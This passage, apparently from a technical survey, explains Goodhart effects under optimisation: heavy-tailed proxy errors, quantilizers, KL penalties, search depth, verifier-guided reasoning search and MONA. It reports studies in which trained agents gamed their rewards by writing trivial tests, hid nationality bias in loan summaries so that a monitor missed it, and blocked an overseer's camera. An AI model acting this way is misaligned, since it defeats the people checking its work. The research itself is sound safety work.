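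| Correlation | Power-law error: the paper's limit | Power-law error: recalculated turning point | Bell-curve error: the paper's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | top 49% | top 10% | top 12% |
| 0.99 | top 14% | top 3.5% | top 2 in 10¹¹ |
| 0.99995 | top 1% | top 0.3% | no practical limit |

At a correlation of 0.9, the expected true value rises from 0.50 with no selection to 0.75 at the top 49% and 0.90 at the top 10%. It then falls to 0.78 at the top 1% and 0.63 at the top 0.1%. Selecting the top 49% is therefore slightly worse here than selecting the top 1%. Still, even a correlation of 0.99 doesn't justify a q of 0.01 when the error has this tail.

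The last column comes from another rough formula in the paper, exp(−1/(2ε²)), for the case where true value and error both follow bell curves. The formula marks where the correlation among the survivors fades, because their scores are nearly equal and the differences between them are weak evidence of true value. This is not a turning point for expected true value, which rises by ρ² for every unit of score, or 0.81 at a correlation of 0.9, however high the score.

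The safe setting depends on how the error's tail compares with the true value's, so a thick tail on the true value helps. If true values follow a thicker-tailed power law than the errors, the correlation among the survivors approaches 1, and strong selection works better than weak. If the error has the thicker tail, the decline may begin only under very strong selection. In one of the paper's examples, it begins only beyond about the top one in four million.

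Improving the proxy moves the turning point only modestly. In simulations with a very heavy-tailed error (a t-distribution with 2.5 degrees of freedom), Gui and colleagues raised the proxy's correlation with the true value from 0.5 to 0.95. The best n rose from 12 to 32, which is about one nat more optimisation. By n = 512, the true value had fallen from its peak by 0.30 standard deviations with the better proxy and 0.50 with the worse one.

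### KL penalties and catastrophic Goodhart

Rank-based methods such as best-of-n and quantilizing use only the order of the scores. Training with a KL penalty also uses their size, which makes heavy tails more dangerous. A KL limit lets an optimiser favour one very rare action, and Kwa and colleagues show when the proxy rewards doing so.

Their construction moves a probability of c/t onto actions that score above some threshold t. This raises the average score by about c or more, whatever t is. The resulting KL divergence depends on how rare such scores were originally. With c = 10 and a heavy tail in which the chance of a score above t is 1/t³, the divergence is about 0.15 nats at t = 1,000 and 0.0003 nats at t = 1,000,000. With an exponential tail, where the chance is e⁻ᵗ, it is about 10 nats at either threshold.

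When the proxy is heavy-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high average proxy score and a KL divergence from the base distribution arbitrarily close to zero. If the true value is light-tailed, a KL this small leaves its average no better than under the base distribution. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*. They also analyse an optimiser that picks at random among actions above a score threshold, which is a quantilizer whose q shrinks as the threshold rises.

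| Optimiser | Error | Effect on the true value | Needs independent error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Heavy-tailed | Policies exist with unlimited score and no gain | No |
| KL penalty | Light-tailed | Grows without limit as the penalty shrinks | Yes |
| Score threshold | Heavy-tailed | Returns to the base average | Yes |
| Score threshold | Light-tailed | Grows without limit | Yes |

(The results for growth assume that the true value has no upper limit, and the third row assumes that its tail is sufficiently lighter than the error's.) Quantilizers therefore also lose nearly all the benefit of selecting when the error is heavy-tailed and q is small enough, although their cap on harm still holds.

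The first row shows that bad policies exist, but training might not find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that score and KL would both grow, with an outcome that depends on the details of training. They also note that a bounded or light-tailed reward prevents this failure, so developers could squash the scores into a fixed range. This is a problem where extreme outcomes matter, because a stock-trading agent with clipped rewards gets the same reward whether a loss is large or enormous. Squashing also doesn't help with best-of-n or a quantilizer, because it leaves the ranking unchanged.

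Another remedy is to change the penalty. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, prove that a limit on Rényi divergence of order above 1 keeps the expected proxy score finite for a broad class of heavy tails. This prevents the optimiser from reaching enormous scores with only a small divergence, but the remaining gain in score may still not be a gain in true value.

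### When the error depends on the true value

Kwa and colleagues doubt that real errors are independent of the true value, and dependence can undo the reassuring results for light tails. Suppose the errors in the earlier example of actions worth 0 and 1 still follow bell curves, but with a standard deviation of 2 for the bad actions and 1 for the good ones. The probability that an action is good is then 67% at a score of 2, 45% at 3 and 1.5% at 5. Yudkowsky's example of the ten actions worked the same way.

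Gui and colleagues prove that when the proxy's errors follow a bell curve and are widest at one level of true value, strong selection picks actions from that level. If that level is the worst one, best-of-n eventually does worse than picking at random. Heavy-tailed error that is independent of true value can't cause this in the limit. In their simulations, true values ran from −1.73 to 1.73 and averaged zero. When the correlation between proxy and true value was 0.5, the best n was 4, and by n = 512 the selected action's true value had dropped by 1.94, to below average. When the correlation was 0.8, the best n was 32, although the proxy ranked pairs of actions correctly 83% of the time.

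An unbiased proxy can still fail under strong selection. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true values follow a bell curve and the proxy is exact except for middling actions, those within one standard deviation of the average, whose errors follow a bell curve with mean zero and a standard deviation of 2. As the cutoff rises, middling actions crowd out the excellent ones, and the expected true value returns to the average. In the worst case in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, the errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of true value, but their tails are thicker where the true value is lower, and strong enough selection makes the outcome infinitely bad. Checking the average and variance of the errors would not reveal the problem.

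Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, work out two kinds of dependence in detail. In the first, true value and error jointly follow a bell curve, with covariance c. If the variances are a for the true value and b for the error, each further unit of score raises the expected true value by

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

With a = 1 and b = 0.25, independence gives 0.80. A covariance of 0.3 lowers this to 0.70, and a covariance of −0.3 raises it to 1.08, because the proxy then understates good actions. The paper calls this case *benign* because the true value keeps rising even though the correlation among the survivors vanishes. It assumes that the true value varies more than the error. Without that assumption, a + c can be negative, and selection lowers the true value from the start. But the proxy is then negatively correlated with the true objective across the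 whole base distribution, so an ordinary test before any optimisation should detect the problem.

In the second case the true value is positive, with an average of 1, and low values come with large, heavy-tailed errors. Selection drives the expected true value to zero, its minimum. Majka and El-Mhamdi reserve the word "strong" for this outcome, and use "weak" whenever the true value stays short of its maximum. They find that the expected true value falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. At a cutoff ten times the smallest possible error, it is about 0.01 under one power law and 0.001 under the next lighter one. This pattern comes from measuring selection by the score. If selection is measured by the fraction kept, q, the tail makes almost no difference, because the expected true value of the top fraction is about q in either case. For someone choosing q, the link between large errors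 and low values therefore matters more than the thickness of the tail.

### Measurements of reward models

Most proxies whose tails researchers have measured are reward models, which developers train to predict human preferences. Kwa and colleagues tested two open ones, Starling 7B and a smaller model based on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 strings of random text with each, and used Starling to score another 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The scores roughly followed a bell curve, except for Starling's scores on random text, which were ambiguous. A targeted search for high-scoring strings also found no exploit that required little optimisation. Using the best string 1% of the time would have taken 13 nats and raised the average score by about 0.02.

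Zhang and colleagues likewise found that common open reward models are roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts, and they added heavy tails to their tests artificially. So catastrophic Goodhart under a KL penalty doesn't look like an immediate problem for these models. Yet developers see the true objective fall under strong optimisation, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that dependence between error and true value causes this. They acknowledge that a better search might still find heavy tails.

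These tests measure the tail of the score, whereas the theorems concern the tail of the error. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) also uses the tail of the score, estimating it separately for each prompt and selecting more cautiously where it is heavy. Here "heavy" means that many answers score close to the maximum of a bounded scale, which differs from its meaning in the theorems. The estimates, from 1,024 answers to each of 500 prompts, varied widely between prompts, so a single strength is unlikely to suit them all. The adaptive method reached higher true rewards than a uniformly cautious one and avoided the decline seen with best-of-n.

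Measuring the error's effect directly requires answers that can be checked for correctness. Gui and colleagues used a 2024 collection of 32 answers per question, covering 13 reward models and five tasks. For each of the 65 pairs of model and task, they compared the accuracy of the top eighth of answers by score with the accuracy of all the answers. The top eighth was more accurate in 59 pairs and less accurate in six, all on short Python programming problems. In four of those six, an answer picked at random was more accurate on average than one chosen with any amount of selection. The wrong programs with top scores tended to look polished. They were longer than other wrong programs and more likely to run without syntax errors and to include documentation.

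A light-tailed score is weak evidence that selection is safe. Starling 7B's scores had looked light-tailed to Kwa and colleagues, but the model produced one of the worst results. On the programming problems, best-of-32 with Starling lowered accuracy by 16.5 percentage points compared with a random answer. Across all the pairs, the spread of the top scores also did worse than chance at predicting where a limit on n would help.

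The result also depends on which model wrote the answers. The eighth of programs that Eurus 7B, another of the six models, scored highest were 13 points more accurate than average when Llama 3 8B had written them, and 13 points less accurate when Claude 3 Haiku had. To learn how a proxy behaves at high scores, designers therefore have to test it on samples from the base distribution they will use.

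## Search depth and planning horizon

The optimisers discussed so far mostly choose among complete actions drawn from a base distribution. A planner builds its actions move by move. It lists the moves it could make, works out where each one leads, and repeats this from each resulting situation to a set depth. Then it scores the final situations and makes the first move towards the best one. Designers can strengthen the search by letting it look further ahead (depth) or consider more options at each point (width).

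### What a depth limit leaves open

Suppose a planner can start with move A or B, and has two options for the second move after each. After the first move alone, the proxy score is 6 for A and 5 for B. The proxy scores for the complete plans are as follows.

| Plan | Proxy score | True value |
|---|---|---|
| A, then C | 6 | 6 |
| A, then D | 5 | 5 |
| B, then E | 5 | 5 |
| B, then F | 9 | −10 |

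A planner that looks one move ahead picks A and then C, for a true value of 6. A planner that looks two moves ahead finds the 9 and picks B and then F, for a true value of −10.

Whether a third level would help depends on the kind of error. In chess, extra depth eventually corrects a bad evaluation, because a deep enough search reaches checkmate, where the rules determine the correct score. But if the proxy doesn't measure the harm from F, searching deeper won't correct the error.

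The depth limit restricts how many situations the planner examines, here six, but not how unusual its plan can be. Suppose people choose B half the time and follow B with F one time in a thousand, so they carry out this plan once in 2,000 decisions. The two-level planner carries it out every time, and would still do so if people chose it only once in a trillion decisions. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would carry out the one-in-2,000 plan at most 5% of the time.

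### When looking further ahead makes play worse

Many game-playing programs use *minimax* search, which scores the positions at the depth limit and works backwards, assuming each player picks their best move. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022) report in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* that researchers in the early 1980s found a family of artificial board games in which deeper minimax search led to worse decisions, an effect known as *lookahead pathology*.

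Choosing the best of several scores also selects for errors. Suppose an evaluator mistakes one lost position in ten for a win, and its errors are independent. A player with two losing moves and no others will see at least one apparent win 19% of the time. With ten losing moves, that rises to 65%.

Most real games do not have this problem. According to Nguyen and Ramanujan, a 2010 analysis by Nau and colleagues found the pathology strongest in games with many moves per position, little similarity between the values of neighbouring positions, and an evaluator with few distinct scores. It did occur in some parts of chess and some versions of the board game kalah. Abramson (2013), in *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax*, ran one program with two evaluators. Deeper search made play worse with the evaluator that detected wins only at the bottom of the tree, but not with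 the one that detected them at various levels.

Nguyen and Ramanujan looked for the same effect in *Monte Carlo tree search*, which grows its tree gradually, spends more effort on promising moves and averages the results below each one. They invented games in which a *critical rate* sets how often a move other than the best one forfeits a win. They generated 500 games for each combination of settings and let the search examine between 10 and 100,000 positions. At a critical rate of 100%, more search led to worse decisions in every configuration. At 90% this happened mainly when there were many moves and the search explored broadly, and at 50% it hardly happened.

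They also proved that a search that explores too evenly can get worse as it goes deeper, even with a perfect evaluator and so no error in the proxy. The averages below good and bad first moves become more alike as the tree deepens, until the search can't tell them apart. Between 40% and 50% of the chess positions they sampled had critical rates above 90%, but they left open whether the pathology occurs in real applications.

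### The empty translation

Machine translation gave an early example of the problem in language models. A translation model assigns a probability to every possible output sentence, and this probability is the proxy for translation quality. *Beam search* builds the sentence word by word, keeping only the few most probable partial sentences at each step. The beam size is the number it keeps, so a larger beam means a more thorough search.

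In one English–German test in the survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), quality peaked at a beam size of 10, and larger beams produced translations that were too short. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) used an exact search that always finds the most probable output. For more than half the sentences in a standard English–German test set, that output was empty. Beam search avoided this only by failing to find the most probable output, which it missed in most cases even with a beam size of 100. Stahlberg and Byrne concluded that these models needed "just the right amount of beam search errors".

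They traced the problem to a bias towards short outputs. A sentence's probability is the product of its words' probabilities, so it shrinks as the sentence gets longer. If a model gives each word of a good 20-word translation a probability of 0.7, the whole sentence has a probability of about 0.08%, so an empty output with a probability of 0.1% is more likely. Sampling from that model would return the empty output once in a thousand tries on average, whereas exact search would return it every time. The good translations may still be near the top of the model's ranking. In an example from *Digging Errors in NMT* (2021), the empty output ranked first and the best translation tenth.

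### Search guided by learned verifiers

Developers now use similar searches to help language models reason. The model proposes several next steps in a solution, a learned *verifier* scores the partial solutions, and the search continues from the best ones. A verifier that scores each step is usually a *process reward model*.

As with the chemical orders, density ratios multiply when selection happens at every step. Suppose a solution has 20 steps. Choosing the best of eight complete solutions makes any one solution at most eight times more likely. Choosing the best of eight candidates at each step can make a particular solution up to 8²⁰, or about 10¹⁸, times more likely, although both methods generate 160 steps in total.

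*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) compared this kind of search with plain repeated sampling. It measured *coverage*, the share of problems with at least one correct finished solution. The table gives the difference in coverage between search and repeated sampling, in percentage points, for DeepSeekMath 7B on problems from the MATH benchmark. "Unfamiliar" means that training left out problems of that level.

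| Problems | Outcome verifier, 1 solution | Outcome verifier, 32 solutions | Step verifier, 1 solution | Step verifier, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 5, unfamiliar | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

Search did better than repeated sampling when each produced one solution, but worse when each produced 32. When the outcome verifier, which estimates the chance of reaching a correct answer, guided the search, 77% to 89% of failures involved the search discarding every partial solution that could still have succeeded, based on the verifier's scores. The comparison favours search at one solution, because search generated eight candidates for every path it kept. It favours repeated sampling at 32, because coverage counts a problem as solved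 if any solution is correct, while in practice something still has to pick out the correct one. But generating more candidates for the same number of finished solutions also failed to help, and sometimes reduced coverage.

Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, instead measured final-answer accuracy, using one 7-billion-parameter model and its process reward model. Across 23 sets of mathematical problems, best-of-8 averaged 72.7%. Beam search reached 71.9% and Monte Carlo tree search 71.2%, neither significantly worse, although both generated considerably more text. A search that always extended the highest-scoring partial solution anywhere in the tree reached only 46.0%. The process reward model's scores correlated with correctness at about 0.5 near the end of a solution, but at only about 0.37 ten steps earlier,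 where step-by-step search relies on them most.

*Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) analyses how these errors accumulate. A search that keeps one path can't recover once it has discarded every route to the right answer. If there is a 3% chance of this happening at each step, the search will fail 60% of the time over 30 steps. A wider search is more likely to include a good candidate, but it also gives bad candidates more chances of a lucky score.

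Their analysis assumes that the verifier's errors are independent and follow a bell curve. Under that assumption, a very wide search should eventually succeed, as best-of-n does, provided that good candidates are a fixed share of the total and score higher on average. Yu and colleagues tested up to 256 candidates at the first step and found that the verifier's selections improved only slightly, levelled off or got worse, so the errors are probably not independent. Joo and Klabjan's method keeps high-scoring paths that differ from one another, because a verifier that overrates one path is likely to overrate its near-copies. The method improved verifier-guided search by 17–35% on average, without retraining.

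### Limiting the horizon of reward

Designers can also limit how far ahead an agent learns to plan. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each action with the rewards that follow it, so an agent can learn to prepare now for an exploit that pays off much later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), a training method that removes this incentive. The agent learns to maximise only the immediate reward for each action plus an approval score, an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. If the overseer sees no point in the first step of an exploit, the agent gets no credit for taking it.

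Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, giving both methods the same rewards.

| Environment | Available exploit | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-driven development | Write trivial tests, then code that only has to pass them | Higher measured reward, worse code | Lower measured reward, better code |
| Loan applications | Hide the applicant's nationality in a summary | Learned to do it | Decisions did not depend on nationality |
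| Camera Dropbox | Block a camera, then score with two boxes instead of one | Learned to do it | Scored with one box |

The first two used the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash and had two steps each. In the loan task, the agent summarised an application without mentioning nationality, then decided on the application from the summary alone. The data were rigged so that nationality always predicted the right decision and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The ordinary agent learned to describe the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and a monitor checking for mentions of nationality didn't catch this. MONA scored about as well as an agent can without using nationality.

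The researchers also varied the horizon in Camera Dropbox, a small grid world. Agents with longer horizons were more likely to block the camera. When the approval scores were noisier, agents needed a longer horizon to do the task at all. Even with a lot of noise, some horizons were long enough for good performance and short enough to avoid the exploit.

MONA doesn't prevent exploits that take a single step. In the programming task, agents sometimes wrote code that listed the expected answer to each test, and the researchers added a penalty for long code to discourage this. MONA also fails if approval depends on what actually happens. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval in the loan task on the decisions of a fixed copy of the model, the agent went back to hiding nationality in its summaries. In Daniel Filan's interview *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*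 (2025), Lindner, one of the MONA researchers, agreed that the dangerous case is an overseer who can foresee a good-looking result but not the bad way the agent will reach it. He thought this unlikely for a person thinking a plan through, but possible for a prediction market.

MONA probably makes agents less capable by keeping them from learning good strategies that the overseer can't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol, which experts at first took for a blunder. They think MONA would have had great difficulty learning it. Filan was less sure, because Lee and the commentators took the move seriously once they saw it. Lindner expects MONA agents to surpass their overseers in many fields, since it is easier to recognise a good research proposal than to think of one. Farquhar and colleagues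 proved that if approval reflects how well an expert would do from that point on, a perfectly optimised MONA agent gets at least as much measured reward as the expert.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tested what happens when a learned model gives the approval. In the original published results for neural-network agents, ordinary training led to the exploit 91.5% of the time and to the intended behaviour 7.7% of the time. With ideal approval, MONA agents never used the exploit and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. Heath's best agent with learned approval also never used the exploit, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, so it may have learned too little to use the exploit or complete the task.

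### Choosing a depth

Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step small enough for the overseer to judge accurately, and well below the size at which one step could do unacceptable harm. They admit that this size is uncertain for very capable agents. They also criticise quantilizers because the right quantile is hard to determine, though the right horizon is also hard to determine.

Nguyen and Ramanujan recommend plotting the quality of a planner's decisions against its search budget before relying on it. This requires a way to check the decisions, which is available in games and mathematics but often not where the concern is hidden harms. It is also useful to know how accurate the evaluator is at different distances from the end of a solution, which Cinquin and colleagues measured. If only the final scores are reliable, it makes sense to generate complete solutions and select among them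 once.

No known result bounds the harm from an agent with limited depth or horizon the way the k/q bound does for a quantilizer. Farquhar and colleagues proved that a MONA agent has no incentive to influence its later rewards, but this doesn't limit the harm from any one action. A shorter horizon also doesn't always mean weaker optimisation. In one of their examples, an agent that looks one step ahead earns a total of 91 and an agent that looks two steps ahead earns −91. A short-sighted agent can also take the first step of a longer exploit, without planning the rest, if that step is rewarded immediately.

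Designers could combine deep search with a quantilizer by drawing complete plans from the base distribution, using the search only to score them, and picking one at random from the top fraction q. The k/q bound holds for any proxy, including one computed by deep search, so extra depth could improve or worsen the ranking but couldn't raise the limit on expected harm. But the agent can only use plans that the base distribution already contains, and good plans have to be common enough that a random pick from the top fraction q is likely to be one of them.

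## How much strength valuable tasks need

The least strength a task requires depends on how often the base distribution produces a good plan. Let s be the probability that a draw from this distribution solves the task. If the proxy ranks every solution above every failure, a quantilizer with q = s picks only solutions, which takes log₂(1/s) bits of selection. A system that can check its own attempts could instead keep drawing until one works, which takes 1/s draws on average.

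| | s = 1 in 100 | s = 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| Selection needed | 6.6 bits | 29.9 bits |
| Density ratio of the solutions | 100 | 1 billion |
| Average draws to find a solution | 100 | 1 billion |
| Cost at one cent per draw | $1 | $10 million |
| Success rate of a 0.01-quantilizer | 100% | 1 in 10 million |

These figures are minimums. If the proxy ranks some failures above the solutions, the task needs more selection, and it may be that no amount is enough. Accepting some failures lowers the requirement only a little. A system that has to solve the harder task only half the time must still make solutions 500 million times more likely, although its KL could be as low as 14 bits.

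Splitting a task into stages makes it much cheaper without reducing the strength it needs. Suppose the one-in-a-billion task has three stages, the base distribution gets each one right one time in a thousand, and the system can check each stage before it starts the next. The system then needs about 3,000 draws, which cost $30. The finished plan is still a billion times likelier than under the base distribution, so the price of computation is a poor guide to how far a system has moved from that distribution.

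### The case that valuable tasks need strong optimisation

Yudkowsky saw limited tasks as a way to limit the AI systems that perform them. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes an artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI with roughly the breadth of human abilities) that carries out orders of limited scope. In principle, its designers could give it only as much power as those orders require. In *Limited AGI*, Yudkowsky says the aim is to avoid running a dangerous search at all, rather than to make sure that the search returns a safe answer. One obstacle is that more power helps with almost any task, so designers would have to block the system from seeking it in many places.

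He applies this to the first AGI in his *minimality principle*. He expects other developers to build their own soon afterwards, and one of those systems to destroy the world unless someone prevents it. The first AGI should therefore carry out the least dangerous plan that would prevent this. He judges danger by the kind of thinking a plan requires, more than by how risky its actions look. For example, the AGI might routinely search for strategies within a single field, but search across all fields only rarely and with the programmers' permission.

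The principle also implies a minimum strength. In an essay on MIRI's website, Yudkowsky remarks that a sponge is very safe but won't stop anyone else from building a dangerous AGI. His example of a sufficient task is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips that train AI systems. He doesn't recommend this, and offers it as a mild overestimate of the power required. He argues that no weak system could do anything comparable, because otherwise people could already do it themselves. Developers also couldn't find a solution by repeated sampling, because they wouldn't get a thousand failed attempts at such a task.

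*Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* accepts that the world may need a large change of course but disputes that a single person, institution or AI must bring it about. If many actors can share the work, each might need far less optimisation. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, raised a different objection in the comments on Arbital's page. He thought an AI that had to ask people for every medium- and long-term decision would be at a huge disadvantage for little gain in safety, and would do better to predict their instructions. Yudkowsky replied that a cautious AI could make a burrito without predicting what people would think of the burrito's long-term effects, and he considered this much easier than making that prediction.

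Yudkowsky's minimum depends on his forecast about other developers. It doesn't apply to someone who wants a system to fix software or prove a theorem. Their minimum is the value of s that the task requires.

### Jermyn's argument against quantilizers

In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Adam Jermyn considers a language model trained on human writing and prompted to continue as a good person who wants to accomplish some task. A single sample from this model is very unlikely to take over the world, but also very unlikely to solve a problem in quantum chemistry. Prompting it to continue as an extremely capable person might raise the output to the level of the best humans, at some extra risk.

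Going further means drawing many samples and keeping the best. The model might then write as a biologist more capable than any alive today, or as a real one having the best insight of their life. It might also write as a deceptive AI pretending to be a biologist. Jermyn concludes that a quantilizer becomes more dangerous as it becomes more powerful. He also thinks it would be uncompetitive, because the computing power it needs grows much faster than the bits of optimisation it gains. Training a larger model for longer would probably be a better use of that computing power.

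The argument about compute is strong for plain sampling. The argument about danger is weaker, because takeover and a chemistry result can both be rare but have different probabilities, and the safety of a setting strong enough to be useful depends on how much those probabilities differ.

One commenter replied that quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems that don't imitate people when the base distribution is safe and the task needs little filtering. The commenter worried more that the training data might not be safe. Developers might also avoid repeating the selection on every run by training a second model on the selected outputs. Another commenter suggested feeding a model's outputs back into its training, so that what counts as fairly good biology research for the model gradually improves. This did not reassure Jermyn, because gradual improvement could still lead from an average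 human to a dangerous system.

Retraining reduces the number of samples needed, but the optimisation strength accumulates with each round. Suppose developers keep the better half of a model's outputs, train a new model to reproduce them exactly, and repeat this with each new model for ten rounds in total. Each round takes only two draws for every output kept, but the final model is a quantilizer with q = 1/1,024 relative to the original, so its expected harm can be up to 1,024 times the original model's average.

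### What repeated sampling can reach

How many bits real tasks need is partly an empirical question. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) sampled up to 10,000 answers per problem from a range of models and recorded coverage, the share of problems solved at least once.

| Model | Task | Coverage, 1 sample | Coverage, many samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | SWE-bench Lite (real software issues) | 15.9% | 56% (250 samples) |
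| Gemma 2B | CodeContests (competitive programming) | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000) |
| Pythia 160M | MATH | 0.27% | 57% (10,000) |
| All eight Pythia models | CodeContests | 0% | 0% (10,000) |

Picking the best of 250 samples applies about 8 bits of selection, and picking the best of 10,000 applies about 13. Fairly mild selection was therefore enough to solve more than half of the software issues, even with a model that is now old. The Pythia result on MATH is probably less impressive than it looks, because the test checked only final answers and a small model can guess some of them. Sampling fails in the last row. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia had seen too little code in training, and no practical amount of selection makes up for that.

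Repeated sampling sometimes solved more problems for less money. Five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the software issues for $10.80 in total, while single attempts with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51. On CodeContests, however, the larger of two Llama 3 models was almost always the better use of computing power, as Jermyn would have predicted.

Picking out correct answers was harder than generating them. As the number of samples per problem increased from 100 to 10,000, the share of MATH problems for which Llama 3 8B produced at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. When majority voting or a reward model chose the final answer, the largest improvement in accuracy over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

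### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Developers rarely generate thousands of samples for each question. Instead, they use *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, in which the model attempts problems with checkable answers and training makes its successful attempts more likely. If this training only makes rare successes common, s for the original model still indicates how much strength a task needs. If it creates new abilities, s could be misleadingly low.

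Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that reinforcement learning mostly makes models more likely to solve problems they could already sometimes solve. They compared trained models with the original models in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The mathematics tests used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the originals overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, the original 32-billion-parameter model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. To check for lucky guesses, they read the original model's reasoning on 25 very hard school-level problems it had solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them.

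*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) followed 29 school-level problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got right only after training. The untrained model solved every one within 64 samples and was right on 23.5% of single attempts.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues repeated the comparison in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026), using 120 problems from the AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition. They drew 512 samples per problem from two Qwen3 models before and after reinforcement learning.

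The researchers also built a hybrid of the smaller pair, which samples from the original model and uses the trained model's token only where the two rank different next tokens highest. The table gives coverage in per cent.

| Samples | 4B original | 4B trained | 4B hybrid | 8B original | 8B trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3 | 19.8 | 19.0 | 19.8 | 28.3 |
| 4 | 20.8 | 29.6 | 29.7 | 27.3 | 42.6 |
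| 16 | 31.0 | 39.4 | 41.7 | 38.6 | 50.1 |
| 64 | 43.3 | 51.9 | 54.7 | 50.2 | 57.4 |
| 256 | 61.6 | 61.4 | 67.5 | 68.3 | 66.8 |

Four samples from the original 4B model, with a perfect check on the answers, do slightly better than one attempt by the trained model. Best-of-4 uses less than one bit of KL divergence and makes any answer at most four times as likely. But the problems vary widely in difficulty. If the original model had the same 10.3% chance on every problem, 16 samples would solve about 82% of them, but they solved 31%. Over a third remained unsolved after 256 samples, so no single strength setting suits the whole set.

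The hybrid shows that a system can move much further from the original model than its gain in accuracy requires. It borrowed about 4% of its tokens, or roughly 250 per answer, and recovered 90.5% of the improvement from training in the main experiment. The original model ranked a different token first in each case, so each borrowed token had a probability of at most one half, and the hybrid is at least 250 bits away from the original. A guarantee based on the density ratio of whole answers would be useless at that distance, even if the changes are harmless. Most of those that Zhang, Lu and colleagues examined in successful answers were ordinary changes of wording.

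The opposing evidence comes mostly from tasks the original model had barely seen. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained small models from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems with 2 to 10 steps. Reinforcement learning never raised coverage at 128 samples on problems of that length. Training on problems with 11 to 14 steps, which the models occasionally solved, raised coverage on those problems and on problems with 15 to 20 steps, which the models had almost never solved. The models had only 100 million parameters, but the experiment controlled exactly what they had seen beforehand. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) likewise argues that models build new abilities by getting better at smaller tasks they can already do.

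The two accounts can be reconciled. Suppose a problem has ten steps and the model gets each right half the time, so it solves the whole problem once in 1,024 attempts. If training raises each step to 90%, it solves the problem 35% of the time. In a test with 100 samples, this would usually look like a new ability, even though the model already got each step right half the time.

Training needs some successes to start from. If s is one in a thousand and the model makes eight attempts at a problem, there is a 99.2% chance that all eight fail. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the model then learns nothing from the problem under a common training method, because the method compares attempts with one another and they all have the same score. They added a few worked solutions from a teacher model for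 problems at or just beyond the limit of what each model could solve in 256 attempts. Across five models, these solutions and further reinforcement learning together raised average coverage at 256 samples by 9.8 points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. When s is too small for selection to work, developers can improve the base distribution instead, but they then need to reassess how safe it is.

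Selection also needs information about which answers succeed. In *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025), Karan and Du matched reinforcement learning on some tests without any reward, by favouring answers to which the original model already assigned high probability. Zhang, Lu and colleagues found no consistent benefit from this method on the AIME problems. In *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026), Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie found that it brought limited gains in mathematics and that rewarding correct answers brought larger ones.

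### Training without a KL penalty

Several published methods for training reasoning models have dropped the KL penalty. *DAPO* (2025), an open training system, omits it from its objective, and *UloRL* (2025), a method for very long answers, follows DAPO in doing so. According to *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), DAPO's developers argued that a model need not stay close to its starting point when moving away improves its reasoning. Another group reported that performance kept improving with scale when they used simple rewards and no KL penalty.

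Yue and colleagues tested a small penalty for moving away from the original model. Accuracy on single attempts was about the same as without the penalty, but coverage at 128 samples was much lower. This is surprising, since staying close to the original model should preserve its variety, but it is only one comparison.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that without the penalty, nothing in the objective refers to the base model. DAPO discourages large changes in a single update, but it measures them from the model's most recent version. If each update could raise a token's probability by 20%, a hundred updates could make a rare token about 80 million times more likely.

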